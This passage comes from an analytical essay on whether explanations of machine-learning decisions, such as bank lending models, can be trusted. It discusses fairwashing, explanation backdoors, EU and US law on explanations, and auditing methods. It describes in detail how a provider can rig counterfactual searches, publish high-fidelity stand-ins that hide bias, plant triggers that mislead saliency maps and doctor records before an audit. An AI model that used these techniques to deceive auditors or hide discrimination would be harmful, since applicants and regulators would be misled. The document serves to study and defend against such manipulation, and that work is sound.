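Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* how a provider can pass this check and still favour one group. Many counterfactual methods start with the applicant's record and change it in small steps. Each step improves a combined measure of the approval score and the size of the change, and the search stops when no small step helps. Two searches from almost the same starting point can therefore end in different places, just as two raindrops that land on either side of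 a ridge can run into different valleys.

The provider trains the model together with a small, fixed adjustment to the input, $\delta$. An auditor who starts from the real records gets advice that requires large changes from both groups, and sees no discrimination. When the provider advises members of the favoured group, it first adds $\delta$ to their records, and the search then finds advice that requires much smaller changes. In one example, $\delta$ changed a man's age by half a year.

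Slack and colleagues tried this with four search methods on the German Credit data, where the disadvantaged group was women, and on Communities and Crime, where it was mostly Black communities. In the most successful case, from the crime data, the average costs were 35.7 for the disadvantaged group and 35.3 for the favoured group, which looks fair. With $\delta$ added, the favoured group's cost fell to 1.8, a factor of about 20. In the other cases it fell by a factor of 1.8 to 4.5. Some of the printed German averages do not match the gaps reported beneath them, so the exact factors for that dataset are uncertain.

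The manipulation was not always well hidden. With DiCE, a popular search method, the average costs on the crime data were 49.6 and 42.6 before anyone added $\delta$, and an auditor might ask about that difference. Slack and colleagues describe the attack as not reducing accuracy, but their figures include a drop from 81.2% to 77.9%.

Starting the search from a noisy copy of the applicant's record nearly removed the advantage on the crime data, reducing the factor from 20.1 to 1.2. Fewer features and smaller models also helped, although cutting a network to a quarter of its parameters lowered its accuracy from 80% to 72%. The attack assumes that the provider knows the auditor's search method. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic because public agencies often publish their tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does.

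### Replacing the explaining system

A provider with an unfair model can also leave it as it is and publish a simpler model as its explanation, such as a short list of rules. Recipients normally judge this stand-in by its fidelity, which here means the share of cases where it gives the same answer as the real model. (The Karlsruhe team used the same word for a distance between saliency maps.)

A stand-in with high fidelity can still mislead. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of 500 men and 40% of 500 women. A stand-in that approves 50 more women halves the gap and still agrees with the model on 95% of applicants. With the same approval rates but 900 men and 100 women, approving only ten more women halves the gap, and fidelity is 99%. The smaller the disadvantaged group, the less its treatment affects fidelity.

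This calculation does not guarantee that a simple rule list can achieve such results. Aïvodji and colleagues addressed that problem in 2019, when they introduced the term "fairwashing" and a program called LaundryML. The program searches for stand-ins that have high fidelity but look fairer than the real model. It can produce explanations of single decisions as well as of whole models.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2021) then repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*. They used four datasets (income, bank marketing, credit default and, again, COMPAS on criminal reoffending), four kinds of complex model, three kinds of stand-in and four definitions of unfairness. They looked for stand-ins that were at most half as unfair as the model they explained. When the stand-in was logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, fidelity remained above 92%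 on the income data, 96% on marketing, 90% on credit default and 81% on COMPAS.

Some of these figures are less alarming than they look. The credit-default models had little unfairness to hide, with gaps between men and women of one to four percentage points. On COMPAS, where the racial gaps were 14 to 31 points, the stand-in could differ from the model on almost one decision in five. A defendant who applied the published formula to his own record would then have a fair chance of getting a result that didn't match the model's decision, and he could take that discrepancy to a lawyer.

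Aïvodji and colleagues found that the fidelity and apparent fairness of fairwashed explanations were usually about as good for people the provider had not designed them for, so testing an explanation on new people may not expose it. The explanations often still worked when the model changed. One stand-in for a neural network on the income data had a fidelity of 95% to that network and between 93% and 95% to three other models trained on the same task. A provider could therefore update its model and keep using the same explanation.

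Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further and call fairwashing a structural risk of all post-hoc explanations, which in their view can never certify that a model reasons fairly. They rely partly on a theorem by Anders and colleagues, which they say proves that no axiomatic post-hoc method can reliably distinguish fair from unfair models. The theorem covers only the gradient and two related methods. But the fidelity calculation supports a milder version of their view, that whenever recipients accept a stand-in that doesn't fully agree with the model, the provider has some freedom to choose where the two disagree.

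### What people believe, and what the explanation compares

Fairwashing works only if it changes what people think. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this with rule-based explanations of a model for bail decisions. According to Baniecki and Biecek's account of the study, the explanations all had high fidelity but used different features, which was possible because the features were correlated. People trusted the model less when an explanation included race or gender, and more when it included features they considered relevant to bail.

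Baniecki and Biecek also describe a study by Schneider and colleagues in which 140 online participants judged whether a model had classified film reviews correctly. Many of them could be deceived by manipulated explanations. Errors are easier to catch in film reviews than in loan decisions, because readers can check the classification against the text, while a rejected applicant has much less information to check.

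A provider can also change only the comparison data, without altering the model or the explanation method. In the opening example, the comparison applicant earned 50,000 euros and lived outside the district, and SHAP assigned −1 to income and −2 to the district. If the bank instead chooses a comparison applicant with the same income who lives in the district, SHAP still assigns −1 to income but 0 to the district. Both explanations are arithmetically correct, but the second hides the discrimination.

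Researchers have automated this trick for less obvious cases. Baniecki and Biecek review attacks that alter or selectively sample the data behind SHAP. Laberge and colleagues, for instance, choose a biased sample that still resembles the full dataset. A recipient who accepts the bank's model and software as genuine still needs to ask whom the bank is comparing her with.

### A tampered model from a supplier

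Many companies buy models or pay someone else to train them, which gives an outsider the chance to plant a backdoor that responds to a secret trigger. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, built backdoors that also control the explanation. Their simplest version changes only the explanation. A "red herring" changes the prediction and directs the explanation away from the trigger, while a "full disguise" changes the prediction but keeps the explanation the original model would have given.

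Researchers retrained a small CIFAR-10 network on ordinary pictures and pictures with a trigger, and specified the explanation they wanted for each. In the basic experiment, the trigger was a white square with a black border that covered 1.6% of the picture. They attacked three explanation methods: gradients, Grad-CAM and a method related to LRP.

In the red-herring tests, the network labelled at least 99.6% of the triggered pictures "automobile". The saliency map could show a square, a fixed random pattern or roughly the opposite of the genuine map, though the last matched its target much less closely. On pictures without the trigger, the network was between 91% and 92% accurate, compared with 91.9% for the original, so a customer who tested it only on such pictures would have no reason for suspicion.

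The simplest version, in which the trigger was supposed to change only the explanation, was easier to notice because accuracy on triggered pictures fell to between 82% and 89%. One network could hold four triggers at once, each with its own false explanation, so a supplier could choose which explanation to show each time.

The best version of the attack depends on the attacker's purpose. Noppel and colleagues report that a full disguise can defeat defences that search saliency maps for triggers. But it would be useless to a malware author, because the explanation would still highlight malicious code in a program that the model classifies as harmless. For an Android malware detector, they therefore built a red herring attack, which makes the detector label the program harmless and the explanation highlight its harmless features.

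Supplied models have the closest match in prediction security, where backdoors were a familiar threat before anyone added false explanations to them. The provider wants to find the tampering and can cooperate with an auditor, but defences have come late. Baniecki and Biecek's survey listed explanation backdoors among the attacks that no defence clearly addressed. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) has since proposed a defence that uses batch normalization extensively, which rescales a network's internal values with averages learned in training.

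### Whether a liar needs any of this

A dishonest bank could falsely tell a rejected applicant that her income was too low. She can't query the model, so the bank doesn't need to retrain it or search for a misleading stand-in. Experiments showing that explanations can be rigged therefore add little to what a recipient should already fear when she has only the provider's word.

The regulator in Slack and colleagues' scenario queries the model herself and runs her own copy of LIME, so the provider does not supply an explanation that it could falsify. To deceive her, the provider must build the deception into the model's behaviour. The same is true of an auditor who receives the model's parameters and computes the gradients herself. These attacks matter because they deceive people who have taken the precaution of not trusting the provider's explanation.

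Fairwashed stand-ins are useful to a liar when recipients can share information. Suppose rejected applicants pool their decisions and check them against the bank's published rules. An invented rule may fail quickly, but a stand-in with 95% fidelity will pass most of these checks. Le Merrer and Trédan studied a similar deception, in which a remote service answers each request with a fair-looking explanation. Baniecki and Biecek report that a user in those experiments needed an impractically large number of queries to expose it.

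A provider that manipulates an explanation by technical means can also deny it more easily than one that simply lies. If a bank falsely gives income as the reason for a decision, the lie may leave a paper trail, and an employee who knows the real reason can contradict it. But a bank that picks the most flattering of several high-fidelity explanations can say that it needed a simple summary and chose one. The lazy developer may want to deceive his own employer, whose compliance staff have full access to the model and would not take his word for it.

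### Cases outside the laboratory

All the attacks described here come from experiments. The researchers wrote the racist classifiers themselves and took only data from COMPAS, so the results are not evidence that its vendor disguised anything. Aïvodji and colleagues present fairwashing by real companies as a possibility and report no case of it. The experiments show that a provider can falsify explanations, but they don't measure how many providers do.

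In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and switched on full pollution controls only for the test. The two-rule loan model works the same way, except that it recognises LIME's artificial applicants instead of an emissions test. Volkswagen was evidently willing to build such software to sell a profitable product that a regulator would otherwise have blocked.

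The comparison also suggests when to expect an attack. Volkswagen had to pass the test to sell its cars. A bank gains little from fooling LIME if no regulator uses LIME to decide whether it may lend, and it would take a legal risk by trying. The incentive grows as explanations become a condition of approval. Until then, simpler methods are probably more common, such as choosing a convenient comparison group or the explanation method that gives the most favorable answer. These require no special skill, and an outsider would struggle to prove that the choice was dishonest.

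The word "often" in the fourth premise therefore lacks support. The premise is sound if it says only that the provider can be the attacker, and that a recipient whose interests conflict with the provider's should plan for this. This weaker premise still separates explanation security from most work on prediction security, because a defence that relies on the owner's cooperation fails when the owner is the attacker.

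## Legal rights to an explanation when interests are opposed

A bank may be able to produce a flattering explanation without rigging anything. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that ordinary explanation methods already leave it enough choice to avoid an embarrassing answer. If they are right, a legal right to an explanation may be of little use to people whose interests conflict with those of whoever provides it.

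### The argument

Bordt and colleagues begin with the purpose of legally required explanations. Someone refused a loan may want to contest the decision or do better next time. A false explanation helps with neither, and the bank may even have designed it to make the decision harder to challenge.

Whether a rejected loan applicant can expect a true explanation depends on what the bank stands to gain. A company that sells skin-cancer software to doctors wants them to understand it, because both sides benefit when it works. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context. A bank replying to a rejected applicant is in an adversarial context, since it knows she may use the explanation against it. They add that people in a long relationship have a reason to be truthful, because a lie would lose them trust later. That reason is weaker in a loan refusal, which is often a single exchange.

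Opposed interests matter more when a decision has no single correct explanation, and Bordt and colleagues argue that for a complicated model no unique "true reason" exists. The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the model itself and, for methods such as SHAP, the reference data. Many of these choices are defensible but lead to different explanations, and nobody can show that one explanation is more correct than another. The bank can therefore pick the explanation that suits it without stating anything false.

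The applicant from the opening example would have got her loan with an income of 50,000 euros, or with an address outside the district. Both explanations are true, and a bank worried about a discrimination claim will give her only the one about income.

### How far the methods disagree

To show how much choice there is, Bordt and colleagues trained a gradient-boosted tree, a common type of model for tabular data, on 1994 US census records. It predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year and was right in 87% of test cases. They explained its prediction for one person with four methods: two versions of SHAP, LIME, and a method that derives importance scores from counterfactuals. One version of SHAP gave a large share of the importance to the person's age, while the counterfactual method ranked capital gains first.

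The paper has similar charts for the first six people in the test data, so the disagreement is not limited to one convenient case. But it doesn't report how often the methods disagree, or by how much. In a comparison of SHAP and LIME on newer census data, many pairs of explanations were alike in some respects and different in others. The experiment shows that a bank could often find a second explanation to choose from, but it doesn't show how often that explanation would hide what the applicant needs to know.

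On the German Credit data, which describe each applicant by 20 features, a common black-box model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every applicant.

The choice of model also affects the explanation. On records of diabetes patients, a linear model and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) made the same prediction in 94% of cases, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. On the German data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted tree also worked for logistic regression, although the models had similar accuracies of 76% and 74%. A bank probably won't choose a much worse model for the sake of its explanations, but two percentage points of accuracy is a small loss.

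Some of this disagreement is legitimate. Two models that use the features differently should get different explanations, and the methods define importance in different ways. Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods measure different things, but argue that this supports their point because the bank can choose which one to report.

Their claim that no true reason exists is stronger than they need, though. For any given model, the question "Would the bank have approved her at the same income if she had lived outside the district?" has one correct answer. The ambiguity arises because "Why was I rejected?" can mean many things. If the law required the bank to answer a specific question, the bank would have much less choice about which explanation to give.

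### Choosing an explanation is not tampering

If a bank adds a second rule to its model to fool LIME, an inspector can find that rule. Bordt and colleagues agree that a code review could in principle expose some attacks of this kind. But an inspector would find nothing odd in the code of a bank that runs four standard explanation methods and sends out the most convenient result.

Inspection can therefore remedy tampering, but it can't stop the bank from choosing the explanation that suits it. Even an inspector who has read every line of code needs a reason to say that the bank should have used SHAP instead of LIME. Penalties for false statements don't help either if each candidate explanation accurately reports what its method computes. To limit the bank's choice, somebody else has to decide which question the explanation must answer.

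Prediction security has no close equivalent, since a customer can repeat a vendor's accuracy test on labelled data of her own.

### What European data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, Article 22 entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to "an explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which is not binding in the way the articles are. Lawyers argued for years over what rights these provisions gave people, and Bordt and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the GDPR contained no general right to an explanation.

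The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) ruling has since made the right much firmer for automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the judges call CK, a contract that cost 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. It did not matter that one company had calculated the score and another had refused the contract. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*.

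Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score that showed a very good credit standing. The Vienna court handling her case saw clear indications that this information was false, because the actual assessment had led to her rejection. If it was false, this is a real case of a company giving a misleading account of an automated decision, without using the techniques researchers have developed for producing misleading explanations. The Court of Justice left it to the Vienna court to establish the facts.

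The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The words "actually applied" mean the explanation must be true. On a natural reading, a bank could not comply by offering a simpler stand-in model that usually reaches the same decisions by other rules. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough either, because an ordinary person would not find it concise and intelligible. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the company must explain this even if its system is complex.

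The Court suggested that an adequate explanation could, for example, tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 candidates of this type per person. The ruling does limit the bank's freedom to choose among them, because a bank that mentioned only the applicant's income would not have told her that it also used her address. If the model had two features, learning that her address was one of them would be enough to alert her to the problem. If it had 20, she would learn that her address was used but perhaps not how much it counted.

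### Who can check the explanation

The Vienna court had appointed an expert to work out what CK would need. The expert's list included the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK verify this, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. The judges asked whether the GDPR guarantees that a person can verify an explanation. They feared that without this guarantee, any company could supply incorrect information.

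The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list or include such a guarantee in its answer. It said only that a person can check whether the personal data held about her are correct, not that she can check how the company used them.

When a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Officials and judges are therefore best placed to compare the explanation with the model. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, but the ruling does not oblige them to test every disputed explanation.

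Enforcing a right to an explanation can take years. CK won a final decision against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, but in February 2025 the Court of Justice was still answering questions about how to enforce that decision.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right for people who are significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, which include systems for scoring the creditworthiness of individuals. The decision need not be fully automated, so a bank cannot avoid the duty by having an employee approve each rejection. The duty falls on the "deployer", the Act's name for the organisation that uses the system. (In the Act, "provider" usually means its developer.)

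Article 86 requires the deployer to explain clearly and meaningfully the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A deliberately false account would hardly be meaningful. But a bank could truthfully say that a low credit score weighed heavily and that a loan officer confirmed the result, without explaining how the model produced the score. As worded, Article 86 requires less explanation of the model than the GDPR does under the Court's reading.

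The date the right takes effect is also unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act generally starts to apply. The AI Omnibus, an amending law the EU published in July 2026, postponed the rules for classifying and controlling this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, so on a literal reading that article already applies.

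Article 86 probably does not help anyone in practice yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not yet apply. Under the Omnibus, systems in use before those rules start, including every credit model in use today, come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank that keeps its old model unchanged could therefore avoid Article 86 even after December 2027, while systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

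Article 86 does not let the affected person query the model. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documentation about a system through the authorities that supervise the market. This documentation may show what data the model uses, but not necessarily whether the explanation given to one applicant was true.

### Notices of refusal in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before neural networks became common. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application to send an adverse-action notice that either gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

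The official commentary on Regulation B explicitly requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored, but it does not require much detail. The lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short or too long, and the commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The commentary also expressly allows the freedom of choice that worries Bordt and colleagues. A lender with a scoring system may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose her income score is 15 points below the first average and 20 below the second, while her credit history score is 18 points below the first and 14 below the second. Credit history is then the top reason under the first method, and income is the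 top reason under the second. This matters little if the notice lists both. But if there are dozens of factors and the notice lists only four, the choice of comparison group could determine whether a reason appears at all.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer lending, said in a circular that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for denying credit even when their algorithms are complex. It warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them. Circulars do not have the force of a regulation, and the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. An applicant therefore has a stronger legal basis in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B than in any circular. She can't inspect the model herself, but regulators can examine lenders, and a court can order the lender to produce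 evidence if she sues.

### Replies to the argument

Courts on both sides of the Atlantic can thus check an explanation, but Bordt and colleagues argue that the explanation then becomes redundant. To check it, an examiner must at least be able to query the model, and with that access she can test directly whether the model treats women or minorities worse, using data she has chosen herself. Testing the model directly is good advice for auditors who can get such access or a substitute for it, such as a cryptographic proof. It is less helpful to a rejected applicant, who can't query the model and first has to decide whether her case is worth a complaint.

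A regulator could also prescribe the method, its settings and the reference data. Such a standard can be useful even if, as Bordt and colleagues believe, there is no objective reason to prefer one plausible method to another. Lenders, for example, must state the cost of a loan using a prescribed formula so that borrowers can compare offers, even though other formulas would have been possible. A prescribed explanation method would remove most of the bank's choices, but the bank could still choose its model.

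Prescribing a method would also tell a dishonest bank which method it has to fool. The attacks on LIME and SHAP worked best when the attacker knew which of the two the auditor would use. A prescribed method would therefore make tampering easier, although it would make it harder for a bank to choose whichever method gives the most favourable explanation. Prescribing one may still be worthwhile, because tampering requires skill, leaves traces and is much harder to excuse than a selective choice of method. A regulator could reduce the risk of tampering by keeping its reference data secret.

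An imperfect explanation may also help because it commits the bank to a statement. If the bank tells an applicant that 10,000 euros more would have been enough, and then rejects someone with that income and otherwise identical data under the same model, the applicant can prove the statement false. Bordt and colleagues themselves mention that individuals could pool the decisions and explanations they receive. In CK's case, the mismatch between the score she was shown and the decision she received gave the Vienna judges grounds for suspicion.

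But this works only against false explanations. A true explanation that leaves out the district will pass every such comparison, and Bordt and colleagues warn that it may persuade people that an unfair decision was justified. An applicant can guard against this if she thinks to ask a specific question, such as whether the bank would have approved her at a different address. European law now gives her a good argument that she is entitled to an answer.

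## How a recipient can check an explanation she did not produce

The fifth premise is that ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal an attack on explanations. These tests run the model on real records and count how often its answers match the known outcomes. The two-rule loan model, which the bank built to fool LIME, gives different answers from the openly discriminating model only for impossible applicants, who never appear in real records. The two models therefore have the same accuracy, however many records the tester collects.

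Models trained to deceive usually lose some accuracy, but often too little to notice. If a model is right 92% of the time, its score on 1,000 test records will usually fall between 90% and 94% by chance, so a test of that size can't reliably reveal a loss of one percentage point. The customer also has no honest version of the model to compare it with. If the bank instead publishes a fairwashed stand-in, the real model's accuracy doesn't change at all.

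Passing a test on ordinary inputs does not show that a model's predictions or explanations can be trusted. A classifier with an ordinary backdoor passes an accuracy test on clean pictures, and so does one that adversarial examples can fool. A tester who suspects the predictions can attack the model herself and score the results against the correct labels. She has no such labels for explanations, so she needs to compare the explanation with some other fact about the model. Which facts she can get depends on her access.

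### One applicant with one explanation

A rejected applicant usually has only her own record, the decision and the explanation. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares her to a guest turned away from a nightclub. The bouncer rejects the guest for the colour of his skin but blames his white shoes. The guest can confirm that his shoes are white and that he was turned away, but both facts are consistent with the bouncer's explanation, so he cannot tell from them that it is false.

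A bank can automate this lie. It makes the decision with its discriminating model. It then invents another model that ignores the protected features but gives this one applicant the same decision, and explains the invented model to her. Each explanation therefore fits the record of the person who receives it. The bank tells the applicant from the district, who earns 40,000 euros, that it requires 45,000. It tells her colleague outside the district, who earns the same and got the loan, that it requires 35,000.

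Suitable models are easy to find, because exactly half of the models that ignore the protected features give the decision the bank needs. For every such model that accepts the applicant, an opposite model rejects her. Le Merrer and Trédan also wrote a procedure for decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions. It replaces each question about a protected feature with the branch the applicant would have taken.

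So nobody can expose such a lie from a single explanation, even if the explanation must be complete and fit the decision.

### Looking for contradictions

The applicant and her colleague could expose the bank by talking to each other. They match on every feature the bank admits to using, but they got different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan call such a pair incoherent, and prove that a model has one if and only if it uses a protected feature. In the worst case, though, a tester may have to search every possible input to find one.

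To see how long the search takes in practice, they trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data and treated four features as protected. They took 50 people the networks had not seen in training and gave each of them the protected features of the other 49. If a swap changes the decision with probability $p$, a tester has a 99% chance of finding at least one contradiction after

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)}$$

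pairs. The table applies this formula to their results.

| Feature swapped | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Foreign worker | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four together | 4.25% | 107 |

(The counts printed in *The Bouncer Problem* run from 160 to 2,555. They are labelled as 99% confidence, but they match 99.9%.)

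These networks had access to the protected features, but nobody had built them to discriminate. A model that relies heavily on such a feature is much easier to detect. In the loan model, moving an applicant into or out of the district changes the decision for everyone who earns at least 30,000 but less than 50,000 euros. If a third of applicants are in that range, 12 pairs are enough to detect the model's reliance on district.

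A regulator with query access can run 1,704 pairs quickly. A private person would have to submit a loan application with invented details for each query, and the bank can block anyone who sends too many. Random values exposed contradictions more often, in 8% of attempts, but produced odd profiles that a provider might recognise.

The tester also has to vary the right feature. If she changes the applicant's ethnicity but the bank uses the district, she will see no change in the decision. She will also miss a lie about admissible features, such as blaming income when the real reason was credit history. She needs the explanation only to learn which features the bank denies using, which supports Bordt and colleagues' point that an examiner with query access can test for discrimination directly.

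### Pooling decisions and explanations

Rejected applicants who can't query the model could pool what they have received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many people would have to take part. They treat a local explanation as a simple rule $g_x$ that is supposed to hold in a region $R_x$ around the person $x$. For example, the bank might tell an applicant that it rejects people like her if they earn less than 50,000 euros. The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

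$$L(x) = \Pr\big[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \;\big|\; x' \in R_x\big]$$

To check an explanation, an auditor needs decisions about other people in the region it covers. If that region contains one applicant in 1,000, a pool of 1,000 applicants will contain one on average. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that, in the worst case, the number of records needed grows almost in inverse proportion to the smallest region's share of the population. They also give a method that works when the regions are large enough.

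With many features, the regions can become extremely small. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model accepts points on the inner and outer spheres but rejects those on the middle one. If a linear rule is used to explain the decision for a point on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of its region, or the region contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is less than a billionth of the data.

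Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg built this example to be difficult, and real credit data may be easier. Their conclusion that a group of users can never audit explanations goes further than their results. They accept that explanations can be auditable for tables with few features, at least with Anchors, a method that looks for rules that cover as many people as possible. Their analysis doesn't cover SHAP, because SHAP's numbers don't come with a region or a rule.

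Most of the difficulty arises because the auditor can only use the records that come in. If she can choose her queries, she can invent as many applicants inside the region as she likes. But the model may then detect the invented applicants and process them differently from real ones, as in the attacks on LIME.

Even if the rules matched every decision, that would prove little. In the segregated city, a rule about income predicts every decision made by the bank that actually lends by neighbourhood. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore treat passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be honest.

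Truthful explanations can at least reduce the number of queries that other audits need. *XAudit* (2022) reports a considerable reduction on average, although the worst-case number remained high. It leaves audits with incorrect explanations to later work.

### Statistical traces of fairwashing

A company accused of discrimination may publish a simple stand-in for its model, and fidelity alone won't show whether the stand-in conceals unfair decisions. Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, look at where the stand-in and the model disagree. Their auditor doesn't need access to the model, only the complainants' records, the company's decisions about them, and the ability to query the stand-in.

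Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of 500 men and 40% of 500 women, and a stand-in for the model approves the same applicants plus 50 more women. The stand-in agrees with the model on 95% of applicants, but it approves one in six of the women the model rejected and none of the rejected men. We would not expect such one-sided errors from a stand-in built in good faith.

The detector, FRAUD-Detect, calculates for each group how often the stand-in approves people the model approved and how often it approves people the model rejected. It then compares the two groups' rates using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between sets of proportions. If the result exceeds a threshold, the auditor concludes that the company has fairwashed its model.

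She can't simply accuse every company whose stand-in looks fairer than its model. Suppose an honest stand-in approves a share $T$ of the people the model approved and a share $F$ of those it rejected, with the same rates for men and women. If the model's approval rates differ by $\Delta$, the stand-in's differ by

$$\Delta_{\text{stand-in}} = (T - F)\,\Delta$$

With $T$ = 95% and $F$ = 5%, a real gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to 18. Imperfect fidelity unintentionally makes the model look fairer. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues describe this part of the difference as irreducible, and the threshold has to allow for it.

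In one experiment on the COMPAS data, halving a stand-in's apparent gap quadrupled the divergence. A company that knows about the detector can look for the fairest stand-in that will still pass. In a test of this strategy, the real model's approval rates for the two racial groups differed by 21.4 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could publish a stand-in with no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 10.7 points.

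A company can still hide half of its bias at the detector's stricter setting and all of it at the looser one. The detector therefore does little to limit such a company, although Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues call it robust. A lower threshold would make bias harder to hide but would risk accusing honest companies. To choose a good threshold, an auditor would need to know how much honest stand-ins diverge for similar models and data.

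The detector is mainly useful for finding evidence of deceit. An auditor who has the decisions and knows each person's sex can calculate the real gap between men and women without looking at the stand-in. If the bank's rules show a much smaller gap and all the errors favour the same group, she has evidence that the bank tried to mislead her. A dozen complainants are too few for this test, and people who sue a bank are not a random sample of its customers.

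### When the audited company supplies the records

All of these checks fail if the records are false. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes an algorithm that a company can use to doctor its data before an audit. The algorithm uses only each person's protected group and the decision about them. At each step it makes the change to a single record that most improves the ratio between the two groups' approval rates, and it stops when the ratio reaches a chosen target.

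A common target for the ratio of approval rates is 0.8, which comes from a US guideline on employment discrimination. The bank with 500 men and 500 women approves 40% of the women and 60% of the men, a ratio of 0.67. If it changes 40 rejected women to approved in its files, the women's rate becomes 48% and the ratio becomes exactly 0.8. The bank would reach the target by falsifying 4% of the records, without changing the model.

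An auditor can guard against this by getting some of the data from another source. If she asks 100 of the 1,000 applicants, chosen at random, for their decision letters, she has about a 98% chance of finding at least one of the 40 false entries. Even one proven forgery is hard to explain away. The check is tedious, but it requires no access to the model.

### Cryptographic proof

The bank may refuse to show anyone its model because the model is valuable. Cryptography lets the bank prove facts about the model without revealing it.

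The bank first publishes a commitment, which is a short string of characters computed from the model's parameters. Nobody can work out the parameters from the string, and the bank can't later produce different parameters that match it. A zero-knowledge proof then lets the bank convince a customer that it did a particular calculation correctly on the committed parameters, without revealing anything else about them. If the calculation was wrong, the proof will fail her check except with negligible probability.

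Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, combined the two for LIME explanations. The procedure has six steps:

1. Before any applications arrive, the bank commits to its model. It also fixes LIME's settings, either publicly or in a commitment.
2. The bank commits to a random number, and the customer sends a random number of her own with her application.
3. The bank feeds the sum of the two numbers into a hash function, which turns it into unpredictable but repeatable values. These determine the altered copies of the customer's record, so neither side can choose convenient ones.
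4. The bank runs the committed model on every copy and, in some versions, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original.
5. It fits a linear model to the results and reports the features with the largest coefficients.
6. It sends the prediction, the explanation and a proof that it followed the procedure, which the customer's computer checks.

The bank proves that the finished linear model is close to the best one, because proving every step of the fitting would take too long. The fitting problem has a dual, a companion problem whose value can never exceed the lowest possible error. If the reported model's error is 10.01 and the bank can show a dual value of 10.00, no other model's error can be more than 0.01 lower. The customer can check this without redoing the search.

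Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets with 14 to 23 features, using 300 copies per explanation. Producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half on a server with 64 processors, although the program did not deliberately spread the work across them. Each proof was at most 13 kilobytes and took about 0.12 seconds to check. The cryptography required rounding the parameters to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

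The neural networks were tiny, with 16 units in each layer and well under 1,000 parameters, and the random forests had five or six trees. LIME's standard setting for tabular data is 5,000 copies, almost 17 times as many as in this test. Even at the test's scale, a bank making 10,000 decisions a day would need about 195 hours of server time each day for the proofs, or eight such servers running around the clock. BorderLIME, a version that first searches for the nearest applicant with a different decision and explains the model there, took nearly five minutes per proof.

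The proof protects customers against several tricks. The bank can't explain an invented model, because the proof covers the model that made the prediction. It can't replace the model after an audit or use a special one for difficult customers. It also has to fix the explanation method and settings in advance, so it can't run four methods on each rejected applicant and send her the result that suits it best.

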